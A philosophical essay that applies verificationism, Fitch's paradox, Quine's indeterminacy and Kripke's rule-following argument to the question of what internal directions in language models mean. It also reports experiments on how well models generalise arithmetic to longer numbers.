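Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge is now blue, and someone gives a model a recent photograph of it and a stack of old guidebooks. If the model responds that the bridge is blue and the guidebooks describe it as orange, it can distinguish evidence about the bridge from evidence about texts. On the anti-realist reading, a model that could do this across the full range of evidence that people recognise would understand "the Golden Gate Bridge is orange" as well as people do. On the realist reading, the same success would be good evidence that the model grasps what it is for the bridge to be orange, but it could conceivably have learned only which kinds of evidence people take to support which sentences.

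A model that takes in only text is harder to judge. Its training and its evidence consist entirely of text, so the acquisition argument applies to it almost unchanged. An anti-realist who counts only the evidence available to the model will conclude that it understands a good deal about what texts report and perhaps nothing about the bridge apart from that. But the same reasoning would imply that the many people who have only read about the bridge have only thought about books, which we don't usually say. An anti-realist can reply that such a person could travel to San Francisco and would know what to look for. It is unclear whether a text-only model has a comparable ability that a camera would let it use.

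The two applications can give different answers. A model that passes the photograph test has abilities that distinguish *the bridge is orange* from *texts mention orange*, but the test doesn't show which content a particular direction has, because the direction might mean something about texts while another part of the model handles photographs. A researcher may understand both contents, and be able to check either by going to the bridge or the library, yet have no way of verifying which one the direction has.

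### When tests separate the rivals, and when they don't

Suppose researchers haven't yet tried the bridge direction on the café review, a test that would help separate *the bridge* from the name as a string. Anti-realists and realists can agree that there is already a fact about what the direction would do on that review, because running a network on a given input is a finite calculation, and even intuitionists accept bivalence where a method is certain to settle the matter. If someone deletes the network before anyone runs the test, the method is gone, but Dummett allows that a statement can be true because someone could have verified it under conditions that nobody can recreate.

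Researchers can know what the direction would do without knowing what it means. If it is active on the café review, one researcher may count that as evidence that it means the string, while another may say that it means the bridge and count the activation as a mistake. Dummett says that it would be intolerable for the meaning of a sentence to be completely fixed while we were still free to choose what to count as showing it true. By this standard, researchers who haven't agreed on what to count as a mistake haven't finished giving "this direction means the bridge" a meaning. A realist can say instead that "means" already has its meaning, and that the researchers are finding out which tests are good ones. This description seems natural, since scientists have often improved their tests for a property without changing the subject, but it assumes that there is a property here to detect.

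*The rivals differ only on inputs that the model will never receive.* There are many such inputs, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens. Suppose that two contents predict the same activity on every prompt anyone ever tries, but different activity on one strange prompt that nobody tries. A realist would treat this case like the café review. Most anti-realists should too, because anyone who thought of the strange prompt could run it in seconds. The model's abilities don't depend on receiving that prompt either, since the weights already determine how the model would respond.

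Nobody could verify in practice the general claim that *no* prompt separates two contents. Dummett's worry about generalisations is mainly about infinite totalities, and a model with a maximum prompt length accepts only finitely many prompts. But a stricter anti-realist might count only tests that people could actually carry out, and 10⁴⁷⁰ is far too many. Wright (1982) admits in *Anti-realist Semantics* that the exact boundaries of our possible awareness may be controversial. Until an anti-realist says where those boundaries lie, "no possible test" has no definite meaning either.

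If researchers had all the evidence there could be, and *the bridge is orange* and *texts about the bridge mention orange* still fit equally well as the content of some state, a realist could hold that one of them was nevertheless the content. On this view, the researchers understand both labels and lack only the evidence to choose between them. The manifestation argument is strongest against the realist in this case. The realist learned the word "means" from cases in which something about use, causes or history favored one answer, and now applies it where, by assumption, nothing does. Someone who wonders about Socrates' sneeze can say what the missing fact would be like, but it is much less clear what a fact about meaning would be like if it made no difference to anything.

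Dummett says that, on the anti-realist view, reality may have gaps, much as a novel leaves some questions about its characters without an answer. But he expects most verificationists to adopt something like intuitionistic logic, and then nobody can identify a particular statement as neither true nor false, because saying that a statement isn't true would mean that it could never have been verified, which is the same as calling it false.

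This gives two different verdicts on the direction. If someone proves that no possible evidence could favour either label, then it is false that the direction means the bridge rather than the texts, and also false that it means the texts rather than the bridge. If researchers have only looked for a test that separates the labels and failed to find one, an anti-realist of Dummett's kind can't assert either label, but also can't assert that there is no fact of the matter. A long run of failed experiments would support underdetermination, but to conclude that the meaning is indeterminate, even an anti-realist needs an argument that no test is possible.

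The same applies to the model's understanding. If every possible exercise of its abilities fitted both contents, an anti-realist would deny that it understands one rather than the other. The photograph test is a reason to doubt that current models' abilities fit both contents this way, at least for models that can use images.

### Can anyone verify the verification principle?

Critics of the Vienna Circle asked how anyone would verify the verification principle itself. No observation seems to support it, and it doesn't look like a truth of logic or a report of what English words mean. So it seems to have no factual meaning by its own standard.

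One reply to the charge that the verification principle refutes itself is to treat the principle as a recommendation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Carnap's suggestion that we replace disputes about which things are real with decisions about which language to use, and a verificationist could treat the principle in the same spirit. A laboratory might sensibly decide to use "this direction means P" as shorthand for a list of test results. Because a recommendation isn't true or false, this reading avoids the charge, but it also gives a realist no reason to believe that there is nothing more to meaning than the tests.

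*The Many Flaws of Anti-Verificationism* (2018), a draft book chapter, defends the verification principle. It argues that the Vienna Circle went wrong by starting from a formal statement of the principle, and that an intuitively acceptable version can meet the usual objections.

The charge of self-refutation is weaker against Dummett's version than against the Circle's. He doesn't offer a rule that sorts sentences into sense and nonsense, and he allows argument to count as verification. If the manifestation argument is sound, it verifies his thesis. Many philosophers think it isn't sound, but they are disputing a premise rather than claiming that the thesis refutes itself.

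### Fitch's proof

The anti-realist reading seems to need the principle that every truth is knowable. In 1963 Frederic Fitch published a short proof that this principle has an absurd consequence. The proof came from an anonymous referee, later identified as Alonzo Church. *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets it out line by line. Here K*p* means "somebody at some time knows that *p*".

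1. Suppose that every truth is knowable: if *p*, then K*p* is possible.
2. Suppose also that there is a truth nobody ever knows: *p* and not-K*p*.
3. Line 2 states a truth, so by line 1 it is possible for somebody to know it: K(*p* and not-K*p*) is possible.
4. But a person who knew this would know both halves: K*p* and K(not-K*p*).
5. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the second half gives not-K*p*, which contradicts the first half.
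6. So nobody could know what line 2 states, which contradicts line 3. If every truth is knowable, there is no truth that nobody ever knows. In other words, every truth is known.

Suppose that one direction in the deleted network meant the bridge and that, because nobody ever examined the network's internal states, nobody ever knows this. Somebody might have found out what the direction meant, but nobody could have found out that *it meant the bridge and nobody ever knows it*, because knowing the first part would have made the second part false.

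Verificationists have several replies. One is to adopt intuitionistic logic. Timothy Williamson pointed out that the last sentence of line 6 doesn't follow in that logic, because ruling out "not-K*p*" isn't enough to establish K*p*. An intuitionist has to accept that no truth is unknown, but can also deny that all truths are known. This reply is hard to accept outside mathematics, because the same logic leads from "nobody ever knows that *p*" to "not-*p*". The fact that nobody examined the deleted network would then be enough to show that its direction didn't mean the bridge.

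Dorothy Edgington keeps classical logic and changes the principle. She requires only that, if something is actually true, someone in some possible situation could know that it is true in the *actual* one. If events had gone differently, a researcher might have known that in the actual situation the direction meant the bridge and nobody ever knew it. But it is hard to see how that researcher could think about our situation in particular, since nothing connects the two.

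Neil Tennant limits the principle to statements that someone could know without contradiction. Dummett, in a later paper, limited it to "basic" statements and defined the truth of complex statements in terms of those. Both restrictions exclude Fitch's conjunction. Critics object that the only reason for these restrictions is to avoid the paradox. Williamson also constructed a similar paradox that he thinks Tennant's restriction does not block, though Tennant disputes this.

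The restrictions look reasonable for the narrower question of what directions mean. "This direction means the bridge" is not a claim about what anybody knows, so Fitch's proof gives no reason to think that it could be true and unknowable. Tennant makes the general point that the proof reveals only truths that are unknowable for logical reasons, whereas realists believe that some truths are unknowable because of their subject matter. The proof refutes the principle that every truth is knowable, but leaves open whether the content of a network's states could be undiscoverable.

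### Quine's route from verification to indeterminacy

Quine argues that verificationists should have been far more radical about meaning. He combines an idea from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce with one from the physicist Pierre Duhem.

1. The meaning of a sentence depends purely on what would count as evidence for its truth (Peirce).
2. Theoretical sentences have evidence only jointly, as parts of larger blocks of theory (Duhem). When a prediction fails, we learn that something in the block is false, but not which sentence.
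3. So a theoretical sentence, taken alone, generally has no evidence of its own to give it a meaning.
4. A translation of the whole theory is therefore correct if it preserves the evidence for the whole. Different translations could do this while disagreeing about individual sentences, because a change in one sentence can make up for a change in another.
5. Nothing makes one of these translations right and the others wrong.

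Quine draws this conclusion about translation between languages, but labels for directions raise the same problem of joint testing. A result counts against a label only together with assumptions about the rest of the network. If the bridge direction is active on the café review, a researcher can drop the label, or keep it and say that other directions interfered or that the model represented the review as being about the bridge.

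We can offset a change in one label by changing another. Suppose that one direction is active when a text mentions the bridge, and that a later stage uses it to produce the word "orange". On one interpretation, the direction means *the bridge* and the later stage gives the colour of the object. On another, the direction means *texts about the bridge* and the later stage gives the colour that the texts mention. If we change both labels together, every prediction about the model's output stays the same. Someone who accepts Quine's first premise will say that neither pair of labels is the right one.

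Quine doesn't treat this as a reason to give up verificationism. He argues that a child learns words by hearing and using them in circumstances that other speakers share, so linguistic meaning can only be a matter of observable evidence. He thinks the Vienna Circle accepted a verification theory of meaning but didn't take it "seriously enough".

The argument creates a problem for Dummett as well as for realists. Dummett wants a theory that specifies what would verify each sentence of a language. If most sentences have no evidence of their own, it is hard to see how there could be such a theory, or how anyone could understand a single sentence by knowing what verifies it. A verificationist about understanding therefore has to resist the second premise or accept that people understand theoretical sentences only in groups.

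A realist will reject the first premise. Even if evidence bears on sentences only in blocks, a sentence whose meaning is a truth condition can still have a meaning of its own. Quine grants that indeterminacy does not threaten an "uncritical mentalist", who thinks of each sentence as a label for an idea stored in the mind. Finding a direction in a network and giving it an index number does not support the mentalist, because it identifies a vehicle for meaning without showing what that vehicle means.

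The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because Quine writes only that we should *expect* many different translations to preserve the evidence and does not prove that they exist. Grigoriev, in *Meaning as Hypothesis*, observes that Quine never explored in detail how indeterminacy follows from the view of meaning he took from Peirce and Duhem. For any particular network, somebody would have to produce the rival sets of labels and show that they fit all the evidence. The pair of labels for the bridge is a start, but it covers only two parts of a network, and a full set would also have to work for all the others.

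Even on Quine's view, some sentences have largely determinate translations. An *observation sentence* is one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation, such as "a red cube is standing on the table" said in front of the table. It has its own evidence, so a translator mostly needs to find which stimulations lead people to agree to it. The nearest equivalent in a language model is probably a direction close to the input that is active exactly when the current token is "bridge". A researcher can check its label token by token without assuming much about the rest of the network, so few other labels would fit. The Golden Gate Bridge direction responds to text in several languages and to photographs, so its label depends on many more assumptions about what the model is doing.

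## Whether a finite history of use can fix a meaning

A researcher can check a direction's label on only finitely many inputs, but the label also covers inputs that nobody has tried. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke set out an argument that no finite record of use can make a word mean one thing rather than another that fits the record equally well. According to the argument, no other fact about the speaker can do so either. Kripke's main examples are people, but he also applied the argument to machines. How far it undermines the idea that meaning is use depends on what counts as use.

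### What counts as use

The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was thinking of what people do together with words. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains his view that an interpretation can't ultimately make someone's way of following a rule correct, because people can interpret the interpretation in different ways too. He looked instead to custom, training and public criteria. If a speaker's only standard were private, whatever seemed right to the speaker would be right. Dummett's link between use and verification is one way to turn this idea into a theory.

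Conceptual role semantics says that a concept gets its meaning from its use inside the head, that is, from its relations to the thinker's other concepts. One example, from the philosopher Ned Block, is the physical law *f* = *ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the theory to language models. They point out that a country could issue postage stamps made of clear glass, or stamps too small to see. We would still call them stamps, because people would pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered. A model that connects "stamp" with "payment", "letter" and "delivery" in the right way therefore has part of the concept, even if it has never received a picture of a stamp. They conclude that we can tell what a model means only from how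 its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture, training data or training objective.

Robert Brandom's inferentialism also ties meaning to inference, but to the inferences that speakers *ought* to make. Someone who says that the bridge is orange takes on a commitment to its having a colour and loses the right to call it grey all over, and other speakers can hold them to this. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think inferentialism suits language models, partly because Brandom explains meaning through the norms of a language without first requiring speakers to have intentions. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also draws on Brandom, but argues that although a model's sentences can enter a conversation, only the people in it assess claims and bear responsibility for them. Fenoglio thinks that greater capability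 would not change this. The philosopher Gubelmann has argued that training on human feedback does bring models into norm-governed practice. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that a model doesn't understand a reward signal as a reason and can't reflect on whether to accept it.

Distributional semantics, which goes back to the linguists J. R. Firth and Zellig Harris in the 1950s, holds that a word's meaning is the distribution of contexts in which it occurs. It is the theory of meaning closest to the way engineers train language models. But a distribution doesn't distinguish correct uses of a word from mistaken ones. If people started to write "Golden Gate Bridge" under photographs of the Bay Bridge, the distribution would shift a little, and nothing in it would mark the new captions as wrong.

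### Plus and quus

Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who says that you should have answered 5. The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but asks whether your word "plus" has ever stood for addition. Perhaps it stood for a function called *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

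*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done fits quus as well as it fits plus. If you meant quus, 5 agrees with your past meaning, and you were confused when you answered 125.

Kripke admits that the suggestion is wild, but if it is false, some fact must make it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two requirements for that fact. It has to pick out addition rather than quus, and it has to show why 125 is the answer you *ought* to give. The sceptic lets you cite any fact, including facts about your mind, and grants that you remember them all perfectly. If nothing you cite distinguishes plus from quus, the sceptic concludes that there was never a fact about which of them you meant. The same reasoning applies to what you mean now and to other words, since "green" could have meant *green until some future date and blue afterwards*. It also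 applies to the bridge direction, which might mean *the bridge* on every input anyone has tried and *the Eiffel Tower* on the rest.

Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he doesn't endorse either the sceptic's argument or the answer to it that he finds in Wittgenstein.

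Kripke's sceptical argument differs from ordinary doubt about induction, which concerns facts we haven't observed yet. If a network has added a thousand pairs of numbers correctly and we wonder whether it will get the next pair right, we can run it and find out. Kripke's sceptic argues that the meaning of the network's "+" is indeterminate, and would not be satisfied even by a complete list of the network's outputs. If the next output is 125, we have learned one more thing about the network's behaviour, but 125 was a mistake if its "+" means quus.

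### An inner rule

The most natural reply is that you learned a rule rather than just memorising examples. To add *x* and *y*, you count out *x* marbles, count out *y* marbles, push the heaps together and count the lot. The sceptic then asks what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant *quount*. Quounting a heap gives the same result as counting it, unless someone made the heap by combining two others, one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case, the result is 5.

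You can explain "count" by a further rule, but the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too. If you say that some final rule can't be reinterpreted, you have to explain why, which was the original question. A mental image has the same weakness, because someone still has to apply it to new cases in one way rather than another.

### Dispositions

Perhaps to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give sums. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and in the same way it was true that you would answer 125 to "68 + 57" before anybody asked. Kripke has three objections to this view.

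- *Finitude.* Most numbers are so long that you would die before you had taken them in, so you have no disposition to add them. The sceptic can define a function that agrees with addition on every pair you could handle and gives 5 for all the others.
- *Error.* Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that they mean addition and do it badly. But if dispositions determine meaning, they mean a different function, and 28 is the right answer.
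- *Normativity.* A disposition tells us what you will answer, but what you mean should tell us what you ought to answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) follows the debate over the first two. Simon Blackburn answers the finitude objection by arguing that a glass would break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before we could get it there. Your dispositions might likewise extend to numbers you will never reach. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could go to Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With that brain you would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show you have the potential to be world champion.

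Jared Warren tries to solve the error problem by looking only at normal situations, in which the speaker is sober, rested and clear-headed. On his view, you mean addition if you reliably give sums in the great majority of those situations. This deals with slips, but the encyclopedia objects that your answers would be the same if you meant a quus-like function and reliably made mistakes in computing it. To exclude this possibility, Warren seems to need a definition of "normal" that already assumes you mean addition.

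The same objections apply to conceptual role theories, because the way one internal state leads to another is also a disposition. Piantadosi and Hill say a symbol means AND only if it combines with symbols like TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Suppose a network's symbol does this in short sentences but not in long ones. A conceptual role theorist has to say whether the symbol means AND and the network makes mistakes, or whether the symbol means something slightly different and the network makes none.

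### Simplicity

Kripke argues that we can't answer the sceptic by pointing out that plus is a simpler function than quus. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, he says, but the sceptic denies that there is a fact about which function you meant. David Lewis tries to supply such a fact by proposing that some properties are by nature more eligible to be meant than others.

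Kripke also points out that you know directly what you mean by "plus", rather than inferring it as the best explanation of your past answers. This is a fair point about people, but it matters little for a network, since researchers who ask what a network's "+" means don't expect the network to already know.

A realist could say that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state, which doesn't consist in anything else. Kripke concedes that this may be irrefutable, but he calls it desperate because it leaves mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many cases. Boghossian is more sympathetic to the idea, at least for thoughts. It is harder to believe of a neural network, because researchers can list every number and operation in one, and a basic fact about meaning would have to be something not on that list.

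### Correction by a community

Kripke's answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepts the sceptic's claim that no fact fixes what Jones means. We can still say that Jones means addition, provided that his answers agree with ours often enough, especially on easy sums, and that his wrong answers look like slips and aren't as bizarre as 5. Saying so is useful because it lets us expect five apples from Jones when we ask for five. Because other people can correct Jones, what seems right to him can differ from what counts as right.

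A community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask whether all of us mean quus. Boghossian and others object that the sentence "Jones means addition" has its own conditions of correct use, and the sceptic can invent a quus-like rival to those as well. Ruling out that rival requires the kind of fact that this answer does without. Inferentialists avoid the normativity objection because they start with what speakers ought to infer, but they have a similar problem. They have to say what makes one norm the norm in force when a quus-like norm also fits everything that speakers have done.

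It is even less clear how a community could help with internal states. People correct one another's use of the word "bridge", and they correct a model's use of it too, but nobody uses a model's internal directions to converse. The only relevant community is the researchers who correct one another's use of the label for a direction. Their agreement might entitle them to say "this direction means the bridge", but the meaning they ascribe would then be hard to distinguish from one of Egan's glosses.

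### A network has an answer for everything

The finitude objection is weaker against a trained network. If the network always outputs its most probable token, its weights fix an output for every prompt it can accept, including sums that nobody will ever type. We can therefore say what the network would do with those sums without imagining a larger brain.

Even a complete list of a network's outputs would not cover all of addition, because there is no largest number and any limit on prompt length excludes some sums. We could ask what the network would do if we raised the limit, but we might have to alter the network to raise it, and different alterations could lead to different answers. Boghossian makes roughly this point about the brain.

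The error objection remains as strong as before. Suppose that a network outputs 125 for 68 + 57 but gives wrong sums for many twenty-digit numbers. We could say that it adds and makes mistakes with long numbers, or that it computes exactly the function its outputs define, which we can call *netplus*, and never makes a mistake. Both descriptions fit the weights perfectly. The weights determine what the network will do, which the sceptic never doubted, but not which of its outputs are errors.

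*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs a 1984 lecture in which Kripke made this point about machines in general. His example is *nultiplication*, which gives the product of two numbers if both are below some enormous number *N*, and 0 otherwise. If *N* is large enough, nobody will ever give a machine an input on which multiplication and nultiplication differ. We can't show that a calculator multiplies by saying that it would always give the product if it never malfunctioned, because a machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it should, and physics doesn't determine what it should do. It may be a physical fact that a device is malfunctioning *considered as a multiplier*, and another that it is working properly *considered as a nultiplier*, but neither fact determines how we should consider it.

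We can ask what the designers of an ordinary calculator intended it to compute, but Kripke asks what we would say about a machine that had fallen from the sky. Language models are between these two cases. People chose the training objective, which may supply its own standard of correctness, but nobody designed the parts of the network that add. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function can meet Kripke's argument without circularity.

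### Would it help to find the addition procedure?

Suppose researchers examine a network and find that it lines up the digits in columns, adds each column and passes a carry to the next. They would know that the network isn't using a lookup table, and that it has no mechanism that checks whether a number is at least 57 and outputs 5 if so. They would also have a reason to call some of its outputs mistakes. If the network misaligns the columns in numbers of more than twenty digits, describing it as adding with an alignment error explains both its right answers and its wrong ones, whereas describing it as computing netplus only lists them.

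Kripke's sceptic can reply, as before, that describing an activation as "carry one" already interprets it, just as "count" interpreted what you did with the marbles. The sceptic can also grant that the network has no mechanism for quus and still claim that it means quus, because a system can mean a function that it fails to compute, as someone who forgets to carry still means addition.

The second response is consistent, but it requires a distinction between what a system means and what it computes. When a person forgets to carry, we can point to their intention to add, or to their acceptance of correction. Kripke's sceptic would question those too, but they are at least reasons to think that the person means something beyond what they do. If a network has nothing comparable, there is no more reason to think that it means quus and fails than that it means addition and succeeds, and it might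 compute without meaning either.

### Testing for a rule

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use Kripke's argument to criticise the benchmarks used to test language models. A model's training data correspond to your past sums. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, so a good score adds only finitely many more cases, even if the questions are unlike the training data. They also think that the appeal to a community works less well for models than for people, because other people keep correcting a speaker, while a benchmark only compares a model's answers with a fixed record of past judgements.

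One proposal is to test two abilities that let a learner go beyond its examples. *Abstraction* replaces particular values with variables to form a general function. *Recursion* applies a fixed procedure to its own output as many times as the case requires.

Their main experiments used ten openly available models from 2024 and 2025: Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-32B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen2.5-0.5B, SmolLM2-360M and SmolLM2-135M. (Each name ends with the approximate number of weights, in billions or millions.) They turned off the Qwen3 models' option to reason at length before answering. The best systems of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so the scores don't indicate a limit on what current models can do.

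One test of abstraction used 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. In one example, Janet gets 16 eggs a day (*a*), eats 3 (*b*), bakes with 4 (*c*) and sells the rest for $2 each (*d*). The model has to write her income as (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, then apply its own expression to a matching problem about a laboratory that produces ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own expressions. A benchmark of final answers would not have shown this larger gap between the two models.

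With quantities of up to 13 digits, those two scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the correct expression for more than 85% of the original problems. At least for Qwen3-32B, the problem was probably arithmetic with large numbers more than abstraction, since it scored only 45.3% when it was given the values of the variables and didn't have to use an expression of its own.

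In another test, models received the rule and answered yes-or-no geometry questions, such as whether three points lie on one line. OLMo-2-32B correctly answered 57.4% of the 500 questions, but its working was sound for only 17.6%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 80.0% and 69.0%.

The recursion test gave models a rule for adding two numbers column by column and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with the correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, the steps it wrote lead to 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460. Over all the lengths tested, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its written steps, so something other than those steps must have produced most of the correct answers. An observer would therefore be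 wrong about how the model adds if they relied on its written steps, or if they assumed from its correct answers that it had followed the rule.

### Beyond the training lengths

In a separate experiment, Barman and colleagues fine-tuned six models, training them further on examples of addition with numbers up to a maximum length. They then tested the models on longer numbers and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

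| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

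The limit moved when the researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B a scheme that marks which column each digit belongs to. Accuracy rose to 91.8% within the training lengths, 72.9% just beyond them, and 34.2% three or four digits beyond them. The scheme helps to align the digits but contains no instructions for carrying.

They also probed Llama-3.2-1B's activations at the point where the answer begins. After ordinary fine-tuning, a probe recovered the last digit of the first number 87.0% of the time and of the second 98.1% of the time, but it recovered the last digit of their sum only 12.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Another training method, which encouraged the activations to carry numerical information, raised this to 84.8%. But the model's accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer than those in its training was still only 0.1%. Finding the right information inside a network is therefore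 weak evidence that it has a procedure that works for numbers of every length.

Kripke's argument implies nothing about performance, although Barman and colleagues say that the plus/quus problem predicts this kind of collapse. The argument applies equally to someone who never makes a mistake, and a model with perfect scores at every length would not satisfy the sceptic either. Nor does a collapse show that a model means something other than addition, since most people would fail at 35-digit sums in their heads. The experiments test whether an ability extends to harder cases, which is a question about induction. Even a perfect score on them would show mastery only of "another finite extension of uses", which is Barman and colleagues' complaint about earlier tests.

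The results are more relevant to the problem of error. Nobody seriously suspects a person of meaning quus, a function invented by a philosopher, but Llama-3.2-1B actually got most sums right up to fifteen digits and almost none at sixteen or seventeen. It might be an adder that breaks down on long numbers, or it might have learned something that only ever worked on short ones. Researchers could investigate which by looking inside it for a general procedure and for whatever interferes with that procedure at sixteen digits. If they found neither, there would be little reason to call its wrong answers failed attempts at addition, except that people trained it to add.

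## Whether all possible use leaves reference open

A finite record of use fits both plus and quus. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that even if an interpreter knew which sentences a speaker would accept or reject in every possible situation, with slips excluded, this would leave open what the speaker's individual words refer to. According to Haukioja (2017), Putnam's argument is no longer fashionable but remains, with Quine's and Kripke's, one of analytic philosophy's three central arguments about indeterminate reference.

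### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist who has to translate a language without a dictionary, a bilingual speaker or a related language to help. He calls this *radical translation*. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations. Speakers agree when they can see a rabbit and disagree when they can't.

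That more or less settles how to translate "Gavagai" as a whole sentence, because it is an observation sentence. It doesn't settle what the word refers to, which might be rabbits, attached parts of rabbits, or brief stages in a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, and anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could point to an ear, then to a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to favour whole rabbits, but only if the linguist has correctly translated the speaker's expression for "is the same as". If that expression means "belongs to the same animal as", "yes" is also the right answer about rabbit parts.

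The philosopher Gareth Evans objected that a translation must also account for how words combine. Suppose a brown rabbit has one white foot. If "gavagai" referred to attached rabbit parts, speakers ought to accept "white gavagai" when they see the foot, and presumably they don't. A defender of Quine can translate "white" as "part of a white animal". Repairs like this preserve the alternative translation but make it increasingly contrived, and Quine must hold that the contrived translation is no less correct than the simple one.

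### Swapping what every word refers to

Unlike the rabbit example, the *permutation argument* doesn't depend on things that always occur together, because it changes what all the words refer to at once. PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* gives a version in which "cat" applies to "cats\*", which might be cherries. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda 1997) illustrates the idea with three words and five individuals, but three objects and one predicate are enough.

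Suppose the world contains only the Golden Gate Bridge, which is orange, and the Bay Bridge and the Eiffel Tower, which aren't. A small language has a name for each and the predicate "is orange". We can interpret it in the ordinary way, or we can replace every referent with the next object in that list, and the last object with the first.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
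|---|---|---|
| "Golden" | the Golden Gate Bridge | the Bay Bridge |
| "Bay" | the Bay Bridge | the Eiffel Tower |
| "Eiffel" | the Eiffel Tower | the Golden Gate Bridge |
| "is orange" | true of the Golden Gate Bridge only | true of the Bay Bridge only |

"Golden is orange" is true on both the ordinary interpretation and the swapped one, where "Golden" refers to the Bay Bridge and "is orange" is true of the Bay Bridge. "Bay is orange" and "Eiffel is orange" are false on both.

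The same holds for every other sentence of the language. Let *r*(*n*) be the object that a name *n* ordinarily refers to, let *E* be the set of objects that a predicate *F* is ordinarily true of, and let π be the swap. Then:

"*n* is *F*" is true on the ordinary interpretation when *r*(*n*) is in *E*

"*n* is *F*" is true on the swapped interpretation when π(*r*(*n*)) is in π(*E*)

Because π never sends two objects to the same object, these two conditions either both hold or both fail. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" get their truth values from the simpler sentences, so their truth values don't change either. "Something is orange" stays true because π(*E*) has exactly as many members as *E*. If the language had a word for a relation, such as "is taller than", we would apply π to both members of each pair.

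The interpreter also knows what the speaker would say in other situations, for example if a crew painted the Golden Gate Bridge blue. To cover these situations, we let the swapped predicate mean *orange\**, where an object is orange\* if the object that π moves onto it is orange. The Bay Bridge is orange\* exactly when the Golden Gate Bridge is orange. After the repainting, "Golden is orange" is false on both interpretations, even though the Bay Bridge has not been repainted. The two interpretations therefore give every sentence the same truth value in every possible situation.

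Azzouni notes that Putnam always introduces these arguments by discussing two kinds of constraint on reference. Theoretical constraints are sentences that an interpretation must keep true. Operational constraints link sentences to observations, for instance by requiring that "there is a cat here" be true when we seem to see a cat. The swap satisfies both kinds because both apply to whole sentences.

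Putnam took the absurd result that "cat" might refer to cherries as a reason to reject metaphysical realism, the view that the world consists of objects that are what they are however we think of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists must either say that an ideal theory which passes every conceivable test could be false or admit that words like "cat" are massively indeterminate. A realist will want to say that cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that we can reinterpret "cause" as well. Many realists find this unfair, because they meant that causes fix reference, not that a sentence about causes does.

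The swap in the permutation argument changes what the parts of a sentence refer to, but not the situations in which the whole sentence is true. The contents *the bridge is orange* and *texts about the bridge mention orange* are true in different situations, as the case of the repainted bridge shows. So no swap of this kind could turn one into the other, and someone who accepts the argument can still think that use decides between them.

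### Charity

Donald Davidson (1973) and David Lewis (1974) wrote about *radical interpretation*, in which an interpreter starts without knowing a person's beliefs, desires or the meanings of their words, and tries to work out all three. The three are hard to separate. If a speaker looks at the Golden Gate Bridge, which is orange, on a clear day and accepts "The bridge is blue", they may have a false belief about the bridge, or they may use "blue" to mean orange.

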